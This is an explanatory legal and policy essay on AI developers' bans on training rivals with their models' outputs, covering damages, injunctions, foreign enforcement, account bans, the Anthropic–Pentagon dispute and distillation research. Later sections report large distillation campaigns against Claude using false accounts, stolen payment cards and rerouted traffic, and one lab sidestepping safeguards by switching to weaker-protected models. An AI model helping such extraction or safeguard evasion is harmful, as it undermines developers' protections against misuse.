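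These claims are even weaker against a second company that has only downloaded the resulting model. Variant expects US developers to worry increasingly about American competitors that distil open Chinese models, which may themselves have learned from Claude or ChatGPT. It says the American company Thinking Machines, for example, distilled such models for its Inkling model. A company that does this doesn't need to access a US developer's systems or deceive anyone. Even if the Chinese laboratory used false accounts, the developer would have to show that the American company took part in the deception or knowingly received a trade secret.

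Conspiracy law may help if the two companies worked together. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge in the New York case let Reddit pursue a claim that SerpApi and Perplexity had agreed to circumvent SearchGuard. But a conspiracy claim requires both an agreement and an underlying wrong, and downloading a public model is not evidence of either.

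## Damages, injunctions and enforcement abroad

A developer that proves its customer broke a competing-use ban must still show what remedy it should get. US contract law compensates people for broken promises and generally doesn't punish those who break them, so a court will ask how much the breach cost the developer. That is hard to determine when the customer paid for every answer it received.

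### Measuring the loss

The usual award is expectation damages, the sum that puts the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If a supplier fails to deliver $100 worth of flour and a baker has to pay $130 elsewhere, the baker recovers the extra $30. The loss must result from the breach, and the parties must have been able to foresee it when they made the contract. A developer should have little trouble showing foreseeability, because a ban on training competing models makes it obvious that the developer fears losing customers.

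Proving lost profits with reasonable certainty is a bigger obstacle. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants sued the university for breaking a contract to run a clinical trial. Sargon's expert estimated its lost profits at between $220 million and $1.2 billion by comparing the company with the industry's leaders, although its annual profit had peaked at about $100,000. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the estimate as speculative. A large AI developer has a much better sales record, but it would still have to show which sales it lost to this rival and that the breach caused the loss.

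The loss must also come from the particular promise the customer broke. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, Judge Alsup wrote that X had "not alleged any damage resulting from access through unauthorized means", according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*. As Variant explains, the only loss X described at that stage came from the copying and sale of data, and copyright law preempted the claims based on those acts.

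AI developers face the same difficulty. Their access terms are most likely to survive preemption, but if a customer gives a false name and pays full price, the developer may lose only some engineers' time and perhaps some capacity that others wanted. The large loss comes from training, and the promise not to train is the one a court is most likely to override.

### An example with invented figures

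In a hypothetical case, a rival pays a developer the list price of $2 million for a year of API calls. The calls cost the developer $1.2 million to serve, so it earns $800,000 on them. The rival trains a model on the answers and earns a $20 million profit from it in the model's first year. Equally good training data from elsewhere would have cost the rival $15 million more than it paid for the calls.

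The developer could claim lost sales. If customers who would have paid it $10 million went to the rival instead, and serving them would have cost $4 million, the developer lost $6 million in profit. But the rival would not have bought the calls if it had kept its promise, so the developer must deduct the $800,000, which leaves a loss of $5.2 million.

Alternatively, the developer could claim the fee it would have charged for permission to train. It would not have accepted less than $5.2 million, because granting permission would have cost it that much, and the rival would not have paid more than the $15 million it saved. The midpoint is $10.1 million.

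| Measure (all figures invented) | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | $6 million less $0.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Lost sales, if the rival would have launched three months later anyway | $1.5 million less $0.8 million | $0.7 million |
| Fee for permission to train | Halfway between $5.2 million and $15 million | $10.1 million |
| The rival's profit | Not a measure of the developer's loss | $20 million |

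The damages in the second row depend heavily on what the rival would have done without the breach. The rival could argue that it would have trained on answers from an open-weight model whose licence allows this, and launched an equally good product three months later. If so, the breach cost the developer only the sales it lost in those three months. If the rival's customers would otherwise have gone to Google, the developer lost nothing.

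An expert could test the rival's account by retraining the model without the disputed answers and comparing the two versions. Retraining might cost as much as the original training, and the expert would need data that the rival holds. A smaller experiment would be cheaper, but the parties would argue about whether its results applied to the full model.

A developer that claims the permission fee doesn't need to identify lost customers, but if it never sells such permission, it has no market price to cite. Oracle had this problem when it sued SAP over a subsidiary that copied Oracle's software. A jury awarded $1.3 billion for a hypothetical licence, but in 2014 the Ninth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that the figure was too speculative, partly because Oracle had no comparable licences. That was a copyright case, and a court may be even less willing to award a hypothetical licence fee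 for breach of contract.

A liability cap can make all these calculations irrelevant. Under the cap in Anthropic's business terms, the developer in this example could recover at most the $2 million that the rival paid it.

### Profits and fixed sums

The developer would prefer to take the rival's $20 million profit, a remedy called disgorgement. US courts rarely order it for breach of contract. They usually let a party break a promise if it compensates the other side, even when the breach is profitable.

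Courts can make exceptions for deliberate breaches where ordinary damages are inadequate. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), Nebraska had taken more water from a river than an agreement between the states allowed. The Supreme Court made it pay $3.7 million for Kansas's loss and another $1.8 million of its own gain, because water is worth more to farmers in Nebraska than in Kansas and paying only for the loss might have tempted Nebraska to do the same again.

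A developer could say the same about a rival that deliberately distils its model and treats damages as a business expense. But the river agreement was also a federal law, which gave the Court more freedom than it would have in a dispute over a chatbot. The developer would also have to show how much of the $20 million came from its model's answers and how much from the rival's own engineers, computers and sales staff.

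A developer can avoid some of these problems by fixing the damages in advance. Since late 2024, X's terms have set a charge of $15,000 per million posts when someone breaches the terms by viewing or collecting more than a million posts in a day. California courts generally enforce such clauses between businesses unless the amount was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it. They are stricter with consumer contracts. An AI developer could set a similar charge for using its model's answers in training, but it would still need to discover the training and show that copyright law didn't override the promise.

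### Ordering a rival to stop

A developer may care more about getting the rival's model off the market than about collecting damages. Federal courts usually grant a permanent injunction only if the plaintiff has suffered irreparable harm that money can't repair and the order wouldn't impose disproportionate hardship on the defendant or harm the public interest. To get an injunction before trial, the plaintiff must also show that it is likely to win.

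The difficulty of calculating damages can help a party seeking an injunction, because money may not repair a loss that nobody can calculate. Many contracts also state that a breach would cause irreparable harm. Judges consider such clauses but don't have to accept them.

A court could fairly easily order a customer to stop using the service or adding its answers to a training set. Ordering the withdrawal of a finished model is more serious, since businesses with no part in the breach may depend on it. Ordering its deletion goes further still, because if the developer's answers made up 2 per cent of the training data, deletion would also destroy the value the rival got from the other 98 per cent.

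US regulators have obtained orders requiring companies to delete AI models. In 2021, for example, the Federal Trade Commission's settlement with Everalbum, a photo app, required it to delete facial-recognition models built with users' pictures. But the Commission was enforcing consumer protection law, and Everalbum agreed to the order. A judge in a contract case would probably ask why a less drastic order wouldn't be enough.

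Trade secret law offers one such alternative. In *Lamb-Weston v. McCain Foods* (1991), a dispute over a blade for cutting curly fries, the Ninth Circuit upheld an eight-month ban on McCain's sales to remove its head start. A court could similarly keep a distilled model off the market for the months that distillation had saved. This fits the harm better than deletion, but better models appear so often that a few months' delay may leave the model almost worthless to its owner.

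None of these orders would do much about weights the rival had already published. A federal injunction binds the parties, their agents, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so it wouldn't bind a student in Brazil who downloaded the model last month. The court could make the rival take down its download page, and hosting sites might remove other copies if someone asked, but people who already had the file could keep running and sharing it.

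California courts faced a similar problem with DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. An industry group won an injunction against Andrew Bunner, who had posted the code online. In 2004 an appeals court reversed the injunction because the code had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret, and an injunction could not make it secret again.

### Fastcase v. Alexi

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no model developer had sought damages or an injunction for breach of its terms. *Fastcase v. Alexi*, a pending case in Washington, D.C., involves many of the same questions as such a suit would, although the AI company in this case is the customer.

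In December 2021 Fastcase, a legal publisher, licensed its database of US court decisions to Alexi, a Canadian company that sold research memos to lawyers. According to Fastcase's *Complaint* (2025), the contract limited Alexi to "internal research purposes" and forbade any commercial or competitive use. At the time, Alexi's lawyers reviewed every memo before it went to a client. By late 2024 Alexi was selling a chat product that let customers generate memos themselves.

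Alexi admits training on the data, and told Fastcase that this was exactly what it paid "nearly a quarter million dollars" a year for. Fastcase sued in November 2025 for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets and misuse of its trademark. It brought no copyright claim because, as the law firm Proskauer notes, copyright doesn't protect the material at issue.

Fastcase and Alexi agreed on their contract's wording before ChatGPT existed, and both have reasonable arguments about what it means. LawSites' *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week* (2026) reports that Fastcase considers research "internal" only if Alexi does it, whereas customers now direct the research through the chat product. Alexi replies that only its own software searches the database, and that the contract doesn't require a human to do the research. It adds that "commercial purposes" can't cover every paid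 product, because Fastcase knew from the start that Alexi sold its memos.

Fastcase and Alexi's dispute over money resembles the invented example. Fastcase puts the cost of digitising US case law at $5 million to $10 million, many times what Alexi paid each year, and it wants Alexi's profits as well as damages. Alexi argues that Fastcase has not shown that it lost any subscribers. Fastcase also wants a court to order the destruction of any "model weights" derived from its data. If it gets that order, AI developers will have a useful precedent for their own contracts.

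Alexi's contract with Fastcase gave any company that bought Alexi an option to purchase Fastcase's whole archive without restrictions. Alexi says that Clio, a legal software company, discovered this option while buying Fastcase's parent for about $1 billion, and that the breach claim is a pretext for getting rid of it. Fastcase and Clio deny this and say that motive is irrelevant if Alexi broke the contract.

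In June 2026 Fastcase asked Judge Richard Leon to rule without a trial that Alexi had breached the contract (Fastcase, 2026). Alexi asked for the opposite ruling, and Leon scheduled a hearing for 8 July. No decision seems to have been reported since. Even if Fastcase wins on breach, it will have to prove its damages.

Fastcase has an easier case than an AI developer would have in a suit over a chatbot's terms, because Alexi negotiated its contract, dealt directly with Fastcase and admits the training. The court still has to interpret a few ordinary words, and copyright preemption could become an issue because nobody owns the court decisions themselves.

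### Defendants abroad

A US court needs jurisdiction over a foreign defendant before it can order anything. The simplest basis is a clause in which the defendant agreed to that court. Fastcase's contract specified D.C. law but not a D.C. court, so Fastcase relies on Alexi's dealings with a Washington company, its repeated use of servers in the United States and the harm it allegedly caused there. A developer could make similar arguments against a foreign laboratory that sent it millions of requests.

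The developer must then deliver the court papers. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention but objects to service by post, so the papers normally go through its Ministry of Justice, which can take many months. US judges disagree about whether the developer may email the papers instead.

A contract can make it easier to serve legal papers on a party abroad. In *Rockefeller Technology Investments v. Changzhou SinoType* (2020), a Chinese company had agreed to receive notices by courier and to arbitrate in California. It didn't take part in the arbitration, which ended in a $414 million award against it. The California Supreme Court held that the courier deliveries were valid because the parties had waived formal service.

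If the laboratory ignores the lawsuit, the court can enter judgment by default. The developer can collect from the laboratory's US bank accounts or perhaps from money its American customers owe it, but otherwise needs a foreign court's help. No treaty requires China to enforce American judgments, but Chinese courts can do so if they are satisfied that American courts would enforce Chinese ones. A court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment on that basis in 2017.

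Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court in 2022 made it easier to have foreign judgments recognized, but it excluded intellectual property and unfair competition cases. A Chinese court might put a distillation claim in one of those categories. It can also refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that harms China's sovereignty, security or public interest, which is a real risk when the defendant is a leading national AI company.

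Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad than court judgments. More than 170 countries, including the United States and China, belong to the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards except on limited grounds, such as lack of proper notice or a conflict with public policy. Chinese judges who want to refuse a foreign award must first get approval from higher courts, ultimately the Supreme People's Court. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms generally require arbitration for claims for money, so the companies could use the convention to enforce awards abroad.

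An arbitration award still binds only those who agreed to arbitrate. If someone opened the account under a false name, the developer must prove that this person acted for the laboratory, first to the arbitrators and possibly again to a Chinese judge. Collecting a fixed sum is also much easier than getting a foreign court to supervise a model's deletion.

Variant calls Anthropic's potential claims against Chinese laboratories "a right without a remedy", because Anthropic could win a judgment but rarely enforce it. This is probably right for laboratories that hid behind proxies and have few assets in the United States, but a little too pessimistic about awards against a company that used its real name.

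Enforcement abroad depends as much on the country as on the type of claim. Courts in Canada and much of Europe regularly enforce American money judgments under their own laws. A 2019 Hague treaty on judgments now applies in the EU and Britain, but it doesn't yet help American plaintiffs because the United States has signed but not ratified it.

### Cutting off service

A developer that runs its own model can stop serving a customer without going to court. In August 2025 *WIRED* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the release of GPT-5, in breach of Anthropic's terms. According to *WIRED*, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI called such testing industry standard, and Anthropic said it would still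 allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude without having to prove that it had lost money or that OpenAI had trained anything on Claude's answers. No court decided whether OpenAI had breached the terms. If OpenAI had wanted to contest the decision, it would have had to sue to get its access back and do without Claude in the meantime.

Courts seldom give quick help to customers whose supplier cuts them off. After Fastcase stopped sending Alexi new court decisions in December 2025, Alexi asked for an emergency order to restore its access. LawSites' *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) reports that Judge Leon refused because Alexi's harm was "primarily economic", and so not irreparable. A court could refuse a developer's request for an emergency order against a rival for the same reason.

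Courts also tend to uphold a clear contractual right to end a service. Cooley's *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026) describes a suit by users of a free version of Google Apps that Google discontinued in 2022. A federal judge in California found that the contract allowed Google to end the service. Cooley represented Google, but the result is unsurprising.

A supplier that ends a contract without following its terms can itself breach the contract. Alexi says Fastcase's breach notice was too vague to give it a fair chance to fix the problem within the 30 days the contract allowed. Fastcase says it identified the conduct in the notice and waited the full 30 days.

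Ending the service also affects only what the customer has yet to receive. *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes an example from another of Clio's disputes. ROSS, a legal research start-up, paid $900,000 in 2017 for a perpetual licence to a database of court decisions that Clio now owns, and agreed to pay $50,000 a year for updates. ROSS shut down in 2021 and asked in 2026 to resume the updates. Clio refused and sued for a ruling that it owes ROSS no updates, but it does not contest ROSS's rights in the decisions already delivered.

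A rival whose account is banned keeps the answers it has saved and the model it has trained. The developer loses the customer's fees and may gain little unless it can recognise the same customer under another name. Account bans are therefore most effective against companies like OpenAI, which had used Claude openly and wanted to keep using it.

### When the customer is a state

Some customers can respond with powers that no private company has. The Pentagon adopted Claude for some of its work in 2024 and later sought to use the model for "all lawful purposes". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

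In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department could have bought another company's model instead, and Anthropic's lawyer later told an appeals court that it should have done so, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and pointed out that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

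Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. In August Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. But on 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one.

The second statute concerns the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt or deny its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority held that the statute doesn't require a bad motive and that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

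Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute was about deception and subversion. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department found unreasonable. If she is right about the effect of that reading, a developer risks being covered because it can enforce its terms. The department would have been much less worried about a usage ban that Anthropic could not enforce.

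On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

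The appeals court did not hold that Anthropic's restrictions were invalid or order it to drop them, and Anthropic remains free to refuse. But the government's designation also affects Anthropic's business with other defence contractors, so by refusing it can lose much more than one contract. A developer that depends on such business may decide to leave a restriction out of its next government contract.

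## What happened when terms were broken

AI developers have responded to breaches of their terms mainly by closing accounts and, more recently, by accusing companies in public. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction, and this still appears true as of December 2026. By then Anthropic alone had accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, most of them through millions of requests.

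### Why no developer has sued

Henderson and Lemley think the likelier explanation is that the terms might not hold up in court, not that lawsuits cost too much. The largest developers can easily afford lawyers, and a winning plaintiff might recover its legal fees.

Developers do sue over other rights. On 1 July 2026 Anthropic sued Abnormal AI, a security company, over a logo that Anthropic considers too similar to its own. According to Axios' *Anthropic sues AI security firm Abnormal over logo* (2026), the suit was unusual because Abnormal is also a customer. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets and failed. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge did not let xAI amend its complaint again. Unlike a competing-use ban, a trademark can be enforced against people who never agreed to any terms, and a judge can compare the two logos directly.

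These cases fit Henderson and Lemley's explanation, but there are other possible explanations. Most of the companies that developers have accused are in China, where an American judgment is hard to enforce. A defendant could also demand documents about the developer's own training data. A developer can also close an account in minutes without suing.

Anthropic has used that power against American rivals. It cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025 and xAI's in January 2026. Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* links xAI's loss of access to Anthropic's ban on building competing products. xAI had been using Claude through Cursor, a coding tool made by another company. An executive at X, which has the same owner as xAI, responded by calling for Anthropic to be banned from X.

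Anthropic also limited the access that Windsurf, an AI coding service, had to its models after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Anthropic could refuse to supply a company that a rival might soon own, even if that company had broken no promise.

There is less evidence that American laboratories have trained on each other's outputs. Henderson and Lemley mention a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained a model on data from OpenAI's GPT-4. Google denied training its Bard chatbot on ChatGPT data, and the researcher soon returned.

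### Companies that obeyed

Some people have changed their plans because of the terms. When Stanford researchers released Alpaca in March 2023, they prohibited commercial use and gave OpenAI's ban on competing models as one reason.

Databricks, an American data company, had the same problem with an early model called Dolly, which it had trained on OpenAI outputs. Its employees wrote 15,000 new training examples, and in April 2023 it released a second version that customers could use commercially. Databricks had a business in the United States to protect and customers who wanted to know they could use the model safely. Replacing the data took some staff time, but the ban did not stop Databricks from releasing a model.

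A list of known breaches understates how often the terms work, because nobody reports it when a company decides not to train on a rival's outputs. The companies accused below have much less reason to worry about an American lawsuit.

### Accusations against Chinese laboratories

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and repeated the accusation to a committee of the US House of Representatives a year later. In February 2026 Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. Anthropic has published far more detail than either company.

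Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 false accounts to make over 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax. Anthropic says it discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, it says, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

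In June, in a letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company and counted more than 28 million exchanges and about 25,000 accounts. The 28 million figure also appears in the title of Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

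In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers, from campaigns by seven laboratories. The daily averages in the table are rough calculations from Anthropic's totals.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
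| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | No total | – | – |

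Anthropic says Alibaba used the material to train three versions of its Qwen models. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi but received Claude's answers, and Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The totals for these two laboratories may therefore include exchanges that were never used for training.

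If that is right, the laboratories may also have broken promises to their own customers. The forwarded requests contained company documents, working passwords and personal details, and Anthropic thinks forwarding them probably violated the laboratories' terms as well as privacy laws. An affected customer would have a direct contract with the laboratory, and a Chinese customer could sue in China.

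A contract claim against SenseTime would be harder to make. Anthropic says SenseTime trained partly on conversations bought from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' services. SenseTime may not have promised Anthropic anything about those conversations. But Anthropic also says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software, and that use could support a claim if Anthropic can show who accepted the terms.

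### Whether the accusations and bans had any effect

The September totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, almost twelve times the February figure. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times the total Anthropic reported for it in February. The bans and publicity do not seem to have deterred the laboratories.

The increase is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic did not state what period its February totals covered. It can also count only what it detects, and it had five more months to improve its detection before July. But better detection can't easily explain why Moonshot and DeepSeek were still using Claude on this scale months after Anthropic had named them. They plainly knew by then that Anthropic objected.

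Technical measures appear to have had more effect. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to learn hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, which they thought had weaker protection.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the amount of data harvested by about 90 to 99 per cent. If Alibaba's total fell by that much, it would still be between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges in three months. The estimated reduction also depends on Anthropic noticing the traffic that remains.

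The contract terms gave Anthropic clear grounds for closing the accounts, and they may also help if it ever sues. Anthropic says these campaigns typically involve stolen payment cards and other customers' API keys. If a developer was never paid, it can claim the unpaid bill, which is much easier to prove than sales lost to a rival model.

### How the accused and their critics replied

In September 2025, DeepSeek answered OpenAI's earlier accusation in exchanges with the scientists reviewing its R1 paper for *Nature*. It said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which contain a lot of text written by other companies' AI. Training on those pages would involve no account and probably no contract. But this reply came before Anthropic's accusations, which concern direct use of Claude.

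Others accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. The Free Press Journal's *You've Stolen Data Too* reports that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, responded within hours of the February accusations by pointing to Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books. Fortune (2026) also discussed the settlement, which cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, alongside the company's complaints about distillation.

The comparison is partly fair. Judge Alsup, who decided the *X Corp.* case, had ruled in the authors' lawsuit that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The authors' remaining claim was therefore about how Anthropic had obtained the books. The same distinction, applied to distillation, would count against the false accounts much more than against training on the answers.

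### What outsiders can check

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own services. A court would want this kind of evidence, but it would also let the defendant examine the logs. A reader who has only Anthropic's totals can't check how many exchanges there were or who sent them.

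Anthropic also has a reason to emphasise the problem. In its February announcement, it argued for US export controls on AI chips, saying that Chinese laboratories' apparently rapid progress depends significantly on what they take from American models.

The US government supports Anthropic on the main point. In a joint cybersecurity advisory from September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six companies of distilling American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Five of the six are also in Anthropic's report. StepFun appears only in the advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime only in Anthropic's report. The agencies also accuse the companies of using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the advisory does not simply repeat Anthropic's account of its own service.

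The advisory's timeline is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models they list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then the dates they give for the distillation are wrong.

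The agencies also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July, so any such data could have contributed only to the last stages of training. According to Anthropic's own report, Moonshot sent the great majority of its requests to Opus, another family of Claude models. The agencies may have had other evidence or been careless.

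Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under Apache 2.0. That licence doesn't forbid training a rival on the model's outputs, so this item may involve no breach.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a large number of requests doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from the answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

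### How much a student model gains

Early research suggested that models trained on another model's answers learned mainly to sound like it. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed, but more careful tests found little improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

Later experiments found much larger gains in reasoning. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google model. Before the training, it solved 8 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition. Afterward it solved 15. When they trained it on 59,000 examples instead, it solved 16.

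The second result is a reason not to judge a campaign by its size. The Qwen model had probably learned most of the mathematics already, and it learned to work through problems at length from a small set of well-chosen examples. Tens of thousands more examples made almost no difference to its score.

DeepSeek ran a larger experiment with its own R1 as the teacher, so no other company's terms prohibited it. It trained another Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, and the student solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in the same competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small starting model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers, it solved only 47 per cent.

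*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2025) tested distillation using only a model's text output, which is the kind open to outsiders. A fairly small Qwen model trained this way matched a version of GPT-5 when another model graded their answers to everyday chat questions, a much easier test than writing a large program or carrying out a long task without help.

Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories had collected. It also found that a student model could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. These findings fit the experiments on reasoning, but they are hard to compare with published work because Anthropic's report gives no scores or sample sizes.

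Outputs are also only part of what a student model needs. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the result depends partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and partly on its computing power. All of the students in these experiments began as capable models that had already cost a lot of money to train.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open-weight models and is among the best-known sceptics, argued after the February accusations that 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's models as a whole. He took the larger totals for Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. The *s1* result suggests that 150,000 examples could noticeably improve one skill, but a leading model needs to be good at thousands of things. Lambert's argument applies only to the February figure, and 12.1 million exchanges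 in two weeks are much harder to dismiss, even if some of them only served DeepSeek's customers.

Distillation probably saves a capable laboratory time and money. A strong model can supply worked examples that would otherwise be expensive to produce, and it can grade a student model's attempts, which Anthropic says several of the laboratories used Claude to do. But the laboratory still has to build the underlying model, buy or rent the chips, and turn the examples into a product.

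### The gap between open and closed models

If Chinese laboratories gain a lot from distillation, their models should stay fairly close behind the American ones, and they do. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

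The three months between Kimi and Ergo may have causes other than Moonshot's disregard for Anthropic's terms, because the two companies also differ in their staff, their computing power and how much they want to lead in open models. Laboratories everywhere learn from published research and hire from one another. One would expect a small gap if Moonshot distils heavily, but also if it is simply good at building models.

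The size of the gap depends on the measure, too. Raschka used benchmark scores from the company Artificial Analysis, and laboratories can train models to do well on the kinds of question benchmarks contain. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Leading American developers also have stronger models they haven't released, so the gap between the laboratories themselves is larger than either figure.

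Anthropic's new defences may provide a better test. If they really have cut the harvesting of answers by 90 per cent or more, and other American developers do the same, laboratories that depend on distillation should start to fall further behind. December was too early to see this effect, less than two months after Anthropic announced the reduction, because the laboratories could still train on answers they had already saved.

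## Export controls

Moonshot and DeepSeek kept using Claude for months after Anthropic publicly accused them, and breaking the terms seems to have led to little more than some closed accounts. Export controls apply whether or not anyone has agreed to them, and people who violate them can go to prison. But US export controls currently restrict the chips used to train and run AI models much more than the models themselves, and they do little to prevent distillation.

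### How the Export Administration Regulations work

The main US export controls on civilian technology are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that the regulations apply to almost everything in the United States, to American items "wherever located", and to some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. A foreign product with American parts is usually covered only if the controlled parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries. For some sensitive items there is no minimum.

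An item can be subject to the regulations without needing a licence. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, and whether a listed item needs a licence depends mainly on the destination country. An unlisted item, such as an office chair, can go to most countries without one. But even an unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows it is for certain uses, such as building missiles. It usually needs one too if the recipient is on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and others that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy.

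Sending an item abroad is an export, and sending it on from one foreign country to another is a re-export, which can need its own licence. A German distributor that buys advanced American AI chips and wants to resell them to a company in Shenzhen needs permission from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even if it never promised the manufacturer anything. So does the next person who wants to move the chips to another country. With only a contractual ban on resale, the manufacturer would have no contract claim against anyone after the distributor.

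Violating export controls is also legally riskier than breaching a contract. Under the 2018 Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter meant to break the rules. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was about $374,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher.

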